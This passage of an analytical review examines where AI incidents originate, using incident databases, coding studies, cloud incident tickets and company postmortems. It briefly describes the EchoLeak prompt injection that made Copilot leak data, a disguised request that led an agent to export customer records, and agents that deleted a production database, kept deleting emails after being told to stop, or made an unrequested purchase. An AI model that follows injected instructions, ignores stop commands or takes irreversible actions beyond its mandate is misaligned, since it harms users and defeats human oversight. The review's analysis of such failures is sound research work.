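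They therefore estimated the totals from other sources, mainly OpenAI's figures on how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning and how well its models respond.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful responses per relevant conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

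On these estimates, the number of harmful responses rose by two-thirds, even though each conversation became much safer. The researchers classify this pattern as "mitigating". After allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, they gave that classification a probability of about 59%, with a 32% chance that the data were too weak to support any classification.

The direction of change is more reliable than the absolute numbers. The calculation assumes that people use other chatbots the same way they use ChatGPT. It also uses failure rates from what OpenAI called "challenging" conversations, so the true percentages were probably lower in both years. It counts bad responses, not injuries, and can't show whether the improvement came from better weights or better filters around them.

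Still, this is a much better way to assess a trend than counting news stories. The same method could produce separate rates for input, interpretation and handoff, but someone would first have to record the stage at which each failure occurred.

### What a record would need to contain

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) criticises the existing databases for lacking good ways to collect technical information. Ezell and colleagues propose in detail what to collect when a failure involves an AI agent. They sort the possible causes into three groups: the system's design, the circumstances of its use, and errors in how the agent processes information or carries out a task.

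Different records help to test for each kind of cause. The user's prompt and any web pages or documents the agent read can reveal a bad input. The system prompt, the model version and a log of recent changes can reveal a fault in the served model. For tools such as a browser or a payment service, an investigator would want to know what the agent tried to do, what the tool returned and whether any errors occurred. The agent's written reasoning can also help, although it does not always reflect how the model reached its output.

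Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data, a security flaw called EchoLeak. Public information shows that the surrounding software neither filtered out the instructions nor blocked the leak. Without the logs, however, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's request, or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Kumar and colleagues list the flaw as a demonstration because no customer is known to have suffered harm.

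These records cover the agent thoroughly, but not what people do with its output. To identify a failure of interpretation, an investigator would need to know who saw the output, how the screen displayed it, what that person took it to mean and what they did next. For a failed handoff, the record should show who was supposed to receive the warning and whether it arrived. Coroners can often establish such facts by questioning witnesses, but a software log can at most show that somebody opened a message.

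Kumar and colleagues separate incidents in which an agent acted (380) from those in which a person acted on its output (36). Another 69 involved attacks on an AI system or exposure of its data, and two were bounded security tests. The registry covers agents and includes many demonstrations by security researchers, so these counts do not show that people rarely misuse output. Kumar and colleagues also flagged the classification as debatable for 113 of the 487 records, almost a quarter.

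Logs may also be deleted before anyone investigates. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a rule violation. Among incidents in the merged database for which both dates were known, the listed date was a median of 117 days after the harm began. A company that deletes its logs after a month may therefore have lost the earliest evidence before the incident appears in the news.

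### What EU rules require

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. Sidhu and colleagues explain that these include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The deadline is two days for infrastructure disruption, 10 for a death and 15 for other cases. The definition covers only harm that has occurred, so a company does not have to report a dangerous output that an employee caught before it caused harm.

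In September 2025 the European Commission issued draft guidance and a reporting template for consultation. The Commission asks for fairly little about causes at first. A company answers "What went wrong with the system?" and gives the likely cause, but can wait until its final report to give a definite root cause. Sidhu and colleagues worry that open questions like these will produce uninformative answers unless an investigation follows.

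By contrast, an OECD reporting framework has specific categories for overreliance on AI, intentional misuse and human error. It also distinguishes direct causes from contributing factors, and lets the reporter describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. This comes much closer to identifying the stage at which a failure occurred, though it would still depend on the reporter's judgement.

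The third draft of the EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models committed signatories to report the chain of events behind a serious incident and analyse its root cause. Ezell and colleagues pointed out that the EU had not explained how to do this analysis or what information to use. The final code, published in July 2025, requires developers of models that pose "systemic risk" to collect and analyse data after release, but Mengesha and colleagues note that it doesn't specify a method for the analysis either.

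Better reports to the authorities will not necessarily improve the public databases. The EU does not require the authorities to combine or publish the reports, and companies seldom volunteer the information elsewhere. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 matched incidents in their financial filings.

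## Studies that sort public incidents by where they went wrong

The public databases do not record the stage at which a system failed, so researchers have coded the causes themselves from the reports. One group attributed 15% of its incidents mainly to the model's behaviour, while another found unreliable model behaviour in half of its incidents. The two groups studied different incidents and used different attribution rules. The choice of rule probably affects the result more than disagreement between coders about how to apply it.

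### Incidents involving children

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 public incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18, or credibly could have. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor. The researchers gave each incident one "primary failure mode", the mechanism most directly implicated in the harm, and grouped these modes into four families.

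| Family | Main failure modes | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Violation of contextual norms (398); breach of rules or poor governance (227); overreliance or misleadingly human-like design (146) | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | Malicious use (228) | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour | Unreliable performance (128); invented content (47) | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | Leaks of private data (nearly all) | 59 | 4% |

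The families indicate who could have intervened. For example, developers can fix model failures and platforms can limit misuse. Deployment failures are the responsibility of whoever designs the product, runs it or sets its rules. No family corresponds to the input stage, interpretation or handoff.

85% of these failures occurred outside the model only if "the model" means little more than the weights. In 2023, for example, Snapchat's chatbot My AI discussed inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues describe this as primarily a violation of contextual norms rather than a model defect. But the chatbot produced the replies, and a better system prompt or filter might have prevented them, so the served model arguably failed.

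The category "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design" has a similar problem, because it combines a user's mistake with a designer's. It includes the case of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The researchers list the lack of any crisis response to signs of self-harm as a contributing failure, which lies in the software around the model.

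Counting this category and the violations of contextual norms as failures of the served model would raise the model's share from 15% to 56%. Some of those incidents surely are not model failures, but the published counts do not show how many.

The coders also did not always pick the last failure before the harm as the primary one. When a school's weapons detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, they listed the detector's error as the primary failure and the lack of human confirmation before armed police responded as a contributing one.

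### Allowing several causes

For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025), researchers interviewed 16 developers who build software on top of existing AI models and listed the failures that worried them. They then asked 86 other practitioners to rate the importance of each concern from 1 to 5. Two researchers also matched the concerns to the 874 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025. An incident could be matched to more than one concern.

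| Concern | Interviewees who raised it | Average importance | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable model behaviour | 8 | 4.27 | 440 (50%) |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 283 (32%) |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 270 (31%) |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 242 (28%) |
| Problems in the data used to adapt a model | 7 | 4.56 | 66 (8%) |
| Poor storage and handling of data | 4 | 4.35 | 27 (3%) |
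| Leaks of private data from the model | 8 | 4.55 | 18 (2%) |
| Problems in the original training data | 5 | 4.52 | 4 (<1%) |

Developers gave some of their highest ratings to problems with data, which rarely appear in the incidents. Their priorities may still be right, because a journalist can see that a self-driving car ran a red light but not what was in its training data. A flaw in the data will therefore usually look like unreliable behaviour.

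The opposite gap concerns irresponsible use, which includes relying too much on a system's output and using the system for something it was not designed to do. Respondents rated it the least important, but it appears in almost a third of incidents. Gao and colleagues conclude that developers pay too little attention to both irresponsible and malicious use. The ratings are weak evidence for this, since the highest and lowest differ by only 0.35 points and 81% of respondents called irresponsible use very or extremely important. The interviews are somewhat better evidence, because only six of the 16 developers mentioned irresponsible use and five mentioned malicious use.

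The coders found both an unreliable model and irresponsible use in 15.1% of the incidents, or about 132. This overlap is the most useful figure for comparing attribution rules. It includes nearly half of the 270 cases of irresponsible use.

If coders could pick only one of these two causes, assigning all 132 incidents to the model would lower the share of incidents attributed to irresponsible use from 31% to 16%. Assigning them all to the users would lower the share attributed to unreliable behaviour from 50% to 35%.

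### Agents that people could not stop

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied failures between people and AI agents. They defined agents broadly enough to include chatbots and voice assistants, and found 695 incidents in the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They identified 12 failure modes from the reports and allowed each incident to have more than one.

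They also recorded how independently the agent was working. In the 453 "low autonomy" incidents, a person was involved in each of the agent's actions. In the 242 "high autonomy" incidents, the agent did more on its own between a person's instructions or checks.

| When the problem arises | Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the task | Unclear whether the user is dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 | 25 | 88 |
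| During the task | Unclear where information came from | 184 | 40 | 224 |
| During the task | User cannot see what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 | 38 |
| During the task | User cannot easily pause or limit the agent | 45 | 36 | 81 |
| During the task | Agent goes beyond what the user asked | 170 | 91 | 261 |
| After an error | Nobody notices in time | 114 | 38 | 152 |
| After an error | No timely intervention | 6 | 54 | 60 |
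| After an error | Intervention or handoff failure | 25 | 17 | 42 |
| After an error | No effective repair | 22 | 20 | 42 |
| Over time | Agent's behaviour drifts | 43 | 13 | 56 |
| Over time | Agent keeps or extends old permissions | 16 | 28 | 44 |
| Over time | User becomes dependent on the agent | 49 | 5 | 54 |

"No timely intervention" means a problem is visible but nobody has a real chance to prevent its effects. In one case, a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted the production database and backups of the company PocketOS in about nine seconds. In another, a financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records after someone disguised the request as routine administration. The firm had no approval step between the request and the export.

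This mode appears in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and only 1% of the others. This makes sense because an agent that acts alone can finish before anyone checks its work. However, Wang and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from such differences, partly because the high-autonomy incidents are mostly more recent and involve more capable systems.

In an "intervention or handoff failure", someone recognises the problem and tries to stop the agent or transfer control to a person, but the attempt fails. A director of AI alignment at Meta watched an agent called OpenClaw start deleting her emails. She repeatedly used her phone to tell it to stop, but it kept deleting them. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 messages.

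"Handoff" here means a person taking back control after an error, which is narrower than its meaning in the rest of this discussion. A scan report that never reaches the patient's doctor would not normally count, so the 42 incidents are a poor guide to how often information gets lost between people.

The study also cannot show what share of all failures arise in the interaction between people and agents. The researchers excluded 68 candidate incidents because the failure arose elsewhere, for example in a dispute over training data, so the 695 they kept are interaction failures by definition. Those 695 are 91% of the combined 763, but that figure is not a valid estimate of the share either, because many of the 695 also involve an error by the model. For instance, when ChatGPT invented articles and attributed them to the Guardian, the coders recorded that readers could not tell where the information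 came from.

The collection is incomplete even for interaction failures. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had not selected and found that 23 met their criteria. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of those that qualified. All 23 fit the existing failure modes, which suggests that the list of modes is fairly complete.

They argue that what users can see, stop and undo depends on how an organisation sets up an agent, and that the same model can fail differently on the same task under different settings. This is plausible. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen. If it had only been able to report prices, it could not have bought the eggs.

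But the incidents involve different models doing different tasks, so they do not isolate the effect of the settings. A better model might also have understood that the journalist wanted only a price. The researchers suggest testing the effect of the settings by changing only them and keeping the model and task fixed.

### Workplace incidents and developers' choices

*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez et al., 2026) attributes many workplace incidents to developers. The researchers used GPT-5 to identify 286 workplace incidents among 1,256 entries in the AI Incident Database. Of these, 214 involved at least one of 171 tasks, such as drafting legal documents, for which they had survey data.

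The survey asked 202 workers what they would want from an AI system doing tasks they knew well. It used 12 pairs of opposite traits, such as practical or imaginative, and fast or explainable. GPT-5 then used news reports of the 214 incidents to judge whether the AI had shown a trait that workers did not want, and whether the incident would have happened without that mismatch. It judged that 179 of the incidents (84%) involved a mismatch and would not have happened without it.

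To work out who was responsible, the researchers asked 197 developers the same questions. They attributed a failure to developers if the developers preferred the trait that workers did not want. Counting each task in each incident separately, they reported that developers may be responsible in 74% of cases, but their own counts, 293 out of 378, give 78%.

I don't think either percentage measures how often developers were at fault. The people surveyed had not necessarily built any of the systems that failed, so their preferences are weak evidence of what the developers of those systems intended. The traits can also describe a failure without explaining it. In the legal sector, the most common mismatch was that the AI was too "imaginative", often because it made up court cases. A developer might well want a drafting tool to suggest new ideas but not to invent precedents.

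The 84% figure has a similar weakness. The most common mismatch, in 59% of cases, was that workers wanted a "precise" system and got a "basic" one. A sufficiently precise system would avoid almost any error, so most errors will pass the test of whether precision would have prevented the incident. Other causes can also pass this test, as in Mata's case.

The evidence is better where reporters spoke to the people involved. Amazon's software for managing Flex delivery drivers dismissed people largely based on punctuality and similar measures, with little human feedback. It could penalise them for traffic or bad weather. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues quote an engineer as saying that the benefits of the Flex programme "far outweigh the collateral damage", which at least suggests that someone knew about the harm and accepted it.

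### What organisations did afterwards

An organisation's response to an AI incident can suggest where it thinks the fault lies. If a company retrains its staff, it probably thinks they used the system badly, whereas withdrawing a feature suggests a fault in the product. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, used a language model to look for responses in 9,705 news articles about AI incidents. They extracted responses from 6,893 of them and assigned 23,994 labels, up to five per article.

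The paper extends an MIT list of 23 kinds of safety measure, drawn from published frameworks, with nine that appeared in the news but not on the list. Most of the additions fall into four new groups: restricting or withdrawing a system, legal and regulatory action, financial and market measures, and denial. The nine additions account for 40% of the labels. The paper calls this a 67% expansion, dividing the number of labels for the new kinds by the number for the old ones.

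The frameworks omitted much of what happens after an incident, but organisations' responses are weak evidence about causes. Courts and regulators often impose legal and financial measures, so these may not reflect what the organisation believes about the cause, and a denial mostly shows what a company is willing to admit.

Withdrawing a product can be the quickest way to prevent further harm, whatever the cause. Air Canada suspended its chatbot after an incident in which it paid a refund of only US$482, plus legal costs. The design company Figma disabled a tool that kept reproducing Apple's Weather app. Wang and colleagues note that Figma had no narrower way to control the tool.

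Many organisations also respond to an incident with several measures at once. After a newspaper reported disturbing videos on the YouTube Kids app, YouTube removed channels, added age restrictions, promised thousands of human reviewers and began using machine learning to find the worst content. These measures affect what goes into the system, how the software works and who checks it, so it is hard to infer from them where YouTube thought the main fault lay.

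Popchanovska and colleagues counted articles, so a famous incident can count many times. The AI Incident Database had about five news reports per incident when De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues used it. Despite their paper's title, Popchanovska and colleagues also did not measure whether any of the responses worked.

### How far the coders agreed

Two coders will sometimes agree by luck, especially if one category is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

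κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the fraction of incidents on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the fraction on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% and would agree on 40% by chance, kappa is 0.67. Krippendorff's alpha (α) is a similar measure. By convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones.

| Study | Who coded the causes or responses | Agreement | Sample |
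|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Two people | α = 0.67 | 150 incidents |
| Gao and colleagues | Two people | κ = 0.71 | Two early rounds of 50 incidents |
| Wang and colleagues | Two people | κ = 0.74 to 0.93, depending on the mode | 139 incidents |
| De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues | Language model, checked by two people | κ = 0.90 for traits | 100 incidents |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | Language model, with manual checks | None reported | 300 texts |

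Jiao and colleagues call their findings about failure modes provisional because alpha was only 0.67. If their sample had the same mix of modes as the whole collection, the coders would have agreed on about 17% of incidents by chance. In that case, an alpha of 0.67 means they chose different modes for about 27% of incidents, or roughly 40 out of 150.

The coders disagreed a lot, but this probably affects the totals for the four families less than those for the individual modes. They had the most trouble separating violations of contextual norms from breaches of rules, and improper use from malicious use. Both modes in each pair belong to the same family, so confusing them does not change the family totals.

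Model failures would reach half of all incidents only if 470 incidents (35% of the total) were reclassified into that family and none were moved out. Coding errors are unlikely to cause such a large shift in one direction, but a broader definition of the model could, as the earlier figure of 56% shows.

The higher scores in the other studies are less reassuring than they look. "Intervention or handoff failure" has a kappa of 0.91, but it applies to only 6% of the agent incidents, so the sample of 139 probably contained about eight examples. In the workplace study, the human reviewers saw GPT-5's answers and recorded whether they agreed. They might have agreed less often if they had coded the incidents without seeing its answers.

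High agreement also cannot correct a news story that gets the cause wrong.

### The same incidents under different rules

Two of the studies explain at least one incident differently. An Australian telecoms company used a bot that kept sending technicians out by mistake, and staff could not turn it off. Wang and colleagues classify this as an intervention failure. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues attribute it to design choices, because the engineers needed a system they could override.

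Both descriptions are reasonable, but someone counting failures by stage might place the incident outside the model under the first and in the served model under the second.

Studies also differ on where automated dismissals go wrong. Gao and colleagues give layoffs without human oversight as a typical example of relying too much on AI, which makes them a failure of use. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues blame Amazon's automated dismissals on a design that favoured speed over explanation.

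The claim that most failures occur outside the model holds only under some ways of classifying incidents. It fits the incidents involving children if each is assigned one cause and "the model" is defined narrowly. But unreliable model behaviour contributed to half of the 874 incidents that Gao and colleagues coded, so at most half can be free of any fault in the model's behaviour.

The evidence better supports the weaker claim that how people use or deploy AI contributes to at least a substantial minority of incidents, even when coders can also record a fault in the model. In Gao and colleagues' data, irresponsible use appears in 31% of incidents, and about half of those cases do not involve an unreliable model.

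Including deliberate misuse can raise the share of incidents that originate outside the model. Suppose that 43 of 100 incidents are malicious, the same share as in the merged database described earlier, and that the rest are 30 model errors and 27 mistakes by users or organisations. The share outside the model is then 70% if misuse is included and 47% (27 of the remaining 57) if it is not.

Removing the misuse family has a much smaller effect on the incidents involving children, reducing the share outside the model only from 85% to 81%. Some misuse may remain, though. Of the 447 incidents that involved sexualisation or sexual exploitation, the coders classed 100 as malicious use and 138 as violations of contextual norms. Some of the 138 probably also involved someone who deliberately used AI to make sexual images of a child.

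A fair comparison with the laboratory audits would leave out misuse, because those audits looked for mistakes by people who were trying to get the right result. Misuse is still a serious problem, and better safeguards in the served model could prevent some of it.

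## Engineering records from companies that run AI services

Journalists can rarely find out exactly why an AI system failed, but the engineers who run it can check its logs, settings and recent changes. Engineers attribute most of the failures they record to servers, software and configuration, and hardly ever to the trained weights. The weights could still cause more failures than these records show, because engineers look for departures from normal behaviour and have little reason to record a mistake that a model has been making since its release. Much of what they blame is also part of the model as it is served to users.

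### What goes into an incident ticket

When a large online service malfunctions, a monitoring program or a person opens an incident ticket, a record that engineers add to until they have dealt with the problem. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes this process at Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's GPT models for its cloud customers. After detection, somebody assigns the ticket to a team (triage), which looks for the cause (diagnosis) and gets the service working again (mitigation), often with a temporary fix. The final ticket contains a description of the problem, its severity, the engineers' discussion, the root cause and the steps they took.

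In one example, a monitor raised an alarm because more than 4% of a service's calls had failed in an hour. It attached a list of error messages, a few of which showed that an application's secret keys, which work like passwords, had expired, and this was the root cause. A news story about the same failure would probably have reported only that the service was down.

Tickets leave out much of what reaches the news. When ChatGPT invented court cases for Steven Schwartz, it presumably returned no error message, so an ordinary monitor would not have detected a problem. Providers also seldom learn that a doctor misread a correct answer or never passed it on. Tickets are therefore good evidence about the served model and the software connected to it, but poor evidence about how people interpret answers or pass them to each other.

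### Causes of Microsoft's incidents, 2020–2024

Chen and colleagues studied incidents from June 2020 to February 2024, so their figures describe an early period of generative AI. They used hundreds of thousands of incidents to study detection, and a much smaller set of severe ones with detailed diagnoses to study causes. Company policy prevented them from publishing the exact numbers. They assigned each severe incident one main cause.

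| Cause | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Worn-out graphics chips | 27.2% |
| Configuration | Engineers set up far too few copies of a model during maintenance | 24.5% |
| Code bug | An upload service accepted a badly formatted training file | 21.5% |
| Customer usage | A customer's inefficient queries overloaded a processor | 14.1% |
| Operator error | Staff used expired credentials | 12.7% |

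The list has no entry for the model, so the researchers would have had to put any incident caused by the weights under another heading. They made the list from the tickets, and engineers may not have named the weights as a cause. But the model does seem to have contributed to some incidents.

Bad output was the main symptom in 14.5% of the severe incidents. The model gave poor answers in 10.7% of them, and a content filter let through harmful text or blocked harmless text in 3.8%. The paper mentions hallucinations as an example of bad output, but the possible causes it lists for unexpected output are faulty hardware, misconfigurations, code defects and misuse. A faulty graphics chip can make a model produce gibberish, but engineers sometimes advised customers to switch to a more stable model, which suggests that the original model was part of the problem.

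If "the model" means only the weights, at least 89% of these severe incidents occurred outside it, because only 10.7% involved poor answers and the weights may not have caused all of those. But the served model also includes the chips, settings and code that run the weights. If most of the infrastructure, configuration, code and operator problems count as part of the served model, the share outside it could be as low as 14%, the incidents due to customer usage.

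People rather than monitors detected 38.3% of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. These tools can measure whether a service responds and how fast, but it was often users who noticed bad answers. False alarms were also more common, at 11.0% compared with 3.8% in the other services.

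Incidents took longer to resolve when people reported them than when monitors detected them. Teams also had to transfer 14.3% of the incidents that people reported, compared with 9.3% of those that monitors detected. On average, AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long to resolve as incidents in other services.

The way an incident was resolved often did not show what had caused it. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe incidents, but engineers resolved only 7.6% by changing code, because writing and testing a correction takes time. They often went back to an earlier version instead (15.2%), and in 19.7% of cases the service recovered by itself.

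### Severe incidents in 2025

A later Microsoft study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), classified all 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 on a platform that runs text, image and speech models.

| Cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Inference engine (the software that loads the weights and runs requests) | 94 | 60% |
| Infrastructure | 31 | 20% |
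| Model configuration | 25 | 16% |
| Operations, such as badly set alerts | 6 | 4% |

Most of the engine failures were timeouts or shortages of computing resources. About four-fifths of the 25 "model configuration" incidents involved missing or incorrect headers, the technical information attached to a request. The other five or so were invalid outputs that the researchers attributed to wrong settings. This study has no category for the model's own behaviour either, apart from loading invalid weights, and none of the 25 incidents is listed as that.

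Wrong answers may be so rare in this collection because all 156 incidents have an error code, and a server normally reports success when a model gives a confident wrong answer. The code is usually the general one for a server that cannot complete a request. Even one of the few output problems the paper describes came to light through errors. Under heavy load, a speech model sometimes produced malformed output, and the software that read it failed.

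When an incident had several causes, Ranganathan and colleagues classified it by the cause that appeared first in its written summary, so the label could depend on how an engineer worded the summary. "Requests timed out because a server was failing" might count as an engine failure, and "a failing server made requests time out" as an infrastructure failure. When the team classified 31 incidents a second time, about 90% of the labels matched (κ = 0.89). This shows that they applied the rule consistently, but not that the first cause mentioned was the most important.

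Monitors detected 74% of these incidents before any customer reported them. The figure in the earlier study was 62%, but the difference is weak evidence that monitoring had improved, because the later study covers only severe incidents on one platform and failures with error codes are among the easiest to detect.

### Products built from several components

Many AI products combine a language model with a search system, outside tools and a program that decides what to do next. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) studied 150 incidents in such products. They took 97 from public records of open-source projects and 53 from companies' anonymised reports, and classified each by where the failure began.

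| Category | Typical failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The search index is out of date | 38 | 25.3% |
| Generation | The model invents content when its source documents are poor | 31 | 20.7% |
| Tools | One slow outside service holds up the whole system | 29 | 19.3% |
| Orchestration | The controlling program repeats a failed step endlessly | 28 | 18.7% |
| Integration | Two components encode text differently | 24 | 16.0% |

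Nearly 80% of the incidents began outside the step where the model writes its answer. Some were unrelated to text quality. In one orchestration failure, a program kept retrying after a tool returned a malformed reply and ran up $2,400 in charges over a weekend.

The share for generation depends on how one classifies failures where the model receives bad documents. In 12 of the 31 generation incidents, the model hallucinated because its source material was poor. Attributing those to the source material would reduce generation to 19 incidents, or 13%. But 16 of the retrieval failures involved outdated indexes, and one could argue that a good model should detect when the documents don't answer the question. Adding those 16 to the original 31 would raise generation's share to 31%.

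The sample also favours failures outside the model. Paul and Nandy included only systems with at least two interacting AI components, and only incidents with a documented cause. The company reports came from a small number of organisations, and most of the public reports came from two software frameworks. The percentages should therefore not be applied to AI products in general.

Paul and Nandy cite a study of 705 failures reported by users of the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models. Of these, 45.7% originated in infrastructure or the surrounding software environment, a smaller share than in the Microsoft tickets.

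### Nine days of answers from the wrong documents

One of the retrieval failures shows how a system can give bad answers while every component seems to work. A company used a language model to answer questions from a collection of documents. Systems like this first use an embedding model to convert each document into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and store these lists in an index. When someone asks a question, the system converts the question in the same way and compares it with each document:

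similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the list for the question and d is the list for a document. The score is 1 if the two lists point in exactly the same direction, and lower otherwise. The system gives a fixed number of the highest-scoring documents to the language model, which writes the answer.

A scheduled job rebuilt the company's index with a newer embedding model, but the system kept converting questions with the old one. The two models represent meaning differently, so comparing their numbers gives unreliable results. The average similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.41.

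The search component still returned the usual number of documents because it was set to return the best matches, however poor. The language model then wrote fluent answers from irrelevant text. Nothing crashed, and nobody investigated until a user complained nine days later. Paul and Nandy also mention a separate case, lasting eleven days, in which another fault in rebuilding an index reduced a system's score for answer quality from 0.82 to 0.59.

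This kind of failure, called silent degradation, appeared in 51% of the incidents. It took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for a crash. The true average is probably longer, because the sample excludes failures that nobody noticed.

The harm from a crash is also somewhat limited, because people know they have no answer and can look elsewhere. During a silent failure, they keep acting on wrong answers, much as doctors did with the believable readings from the faulty HbA1c analysers. An incident count hides this difference, because a twelve-minute crash and a nine-day silent failure each count as one incident.

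### Testing safeguards by breaking a system on purpose

Paul and Nandy also built a test system with six components and deliberately introduced 23 faults, one for each type of failure they had identified. To imitate the index problem, for example, they swapped the embedding model without notifying the rest of the system. They ran each test 100 times with and without each safeguard.

| Safeguard | What it does | Result |
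|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Stops sending work to a component that keeps failing | A fault spread to 0.4 components on average, down from 3.8 |
| Quality gate | Checks the quality of an output before the next component uses it | Caught 73% of silent failures |
| Isolation | Gives each component its own memory and usage limits | A fault affected 28% of requests, down from 78% |
| Semantic validator | Checks that an output makes sense as well as having the right format | Caught 81% of errors in meaning |
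| Typed interface | Enforces an exact format for data passed between components | Removed 92% of integration failures |

None of these safeguards changes the language model. The quality gate on the search step required an average similarity of at least 0.62, a limit that would have caught the nine-day failure as soon as the average fell to 0.41. With three or more safeguards in place, the average time to recover fell from 28.7 minutes to 8.4. The gates add a median of about 0.12 seconds to each request, which seems acceptable for most uses.

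These results probably overstate what a company would achieve. The researchers chose both the faults and the safeguards, so they knew what each safeguard had to catch. They compared the safeguards only with basic monitoring, although many companies already retry failed requests automatically. The test also did not reproduce how slowly silent failures are discovered. Its average recovery time without safeguards was under half an hour, whereas silent failures in the real incidents took days just to detect.

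### Anthropic's bugs in 2025 and 2026

Companies sometimes publish a postmortem, a detailed account of a single failure. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) explains that three separate bugs in the company's infrastructure caused the decline.

The first of three bugs appeared on 5 August, when Anthropic's software began sending some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected about 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they distributed traffic, and two days later 16% of requests were misrouted in the worst hour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later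 ones were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. These figures do not measure how many answers were worse as a result.

The second bug was a wrong setting on some servers, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third affected the sampling code, which picks each next word from the most likely candidates. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find these candidates, and a fault in other software sometimes made it drop the most likely one, so users could receive a wrong word even when the model had given the right word the highest probability.

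Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the first bug from 5 August to 4 September. The company's tests missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations, and the three bugs produced different symptoms on different systems. Complaints increased on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. InfoQ quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately.

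Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a similar episode of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | In force | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The default setting made the model reason for less time | 4 March to 7 April | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive |
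| A new line in the system prompt limited the length of its messages | 16 to 20 April | Performance fell by 3% on one test |

The same models worked normally for developers who used them directly through Anthropic's programming interface, which is good evidence that the weights were not at fault. However, the last change did begin with a trait of the model. Anthropic added the instruction because it had found its new model, Opus 4.7, too wordy.

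The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Many Anthropic employees were also using a different version of the product from the one customers had. Anthropic says users' reports allowed it to find and fix the problems. InfoQ (2026) describes an especially thorough report by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 files of Claude Code sessions and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, but the symptoms broadly match.

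All of these faults were in the model as served to customers, but not in its weights. A hospital using Claude could not have corrected them, just as it cannot repair the software inside an analyser.

### Grok's instructions

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update to the code that feeds instructions to the chatbot. An article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes xAI as saying the update was "independent of the underlying language model".

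Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the Grok update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and stayed active for 16 hours. It restored old instructions, including that Grok should not be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct" and should reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI identified the harmful lines through experiments, including ablations, which remove parts of a system to see what changes. The company said these lines made Grok ignore its core values in some circumstances and repeat hateful views from earlier posts in a conversation.

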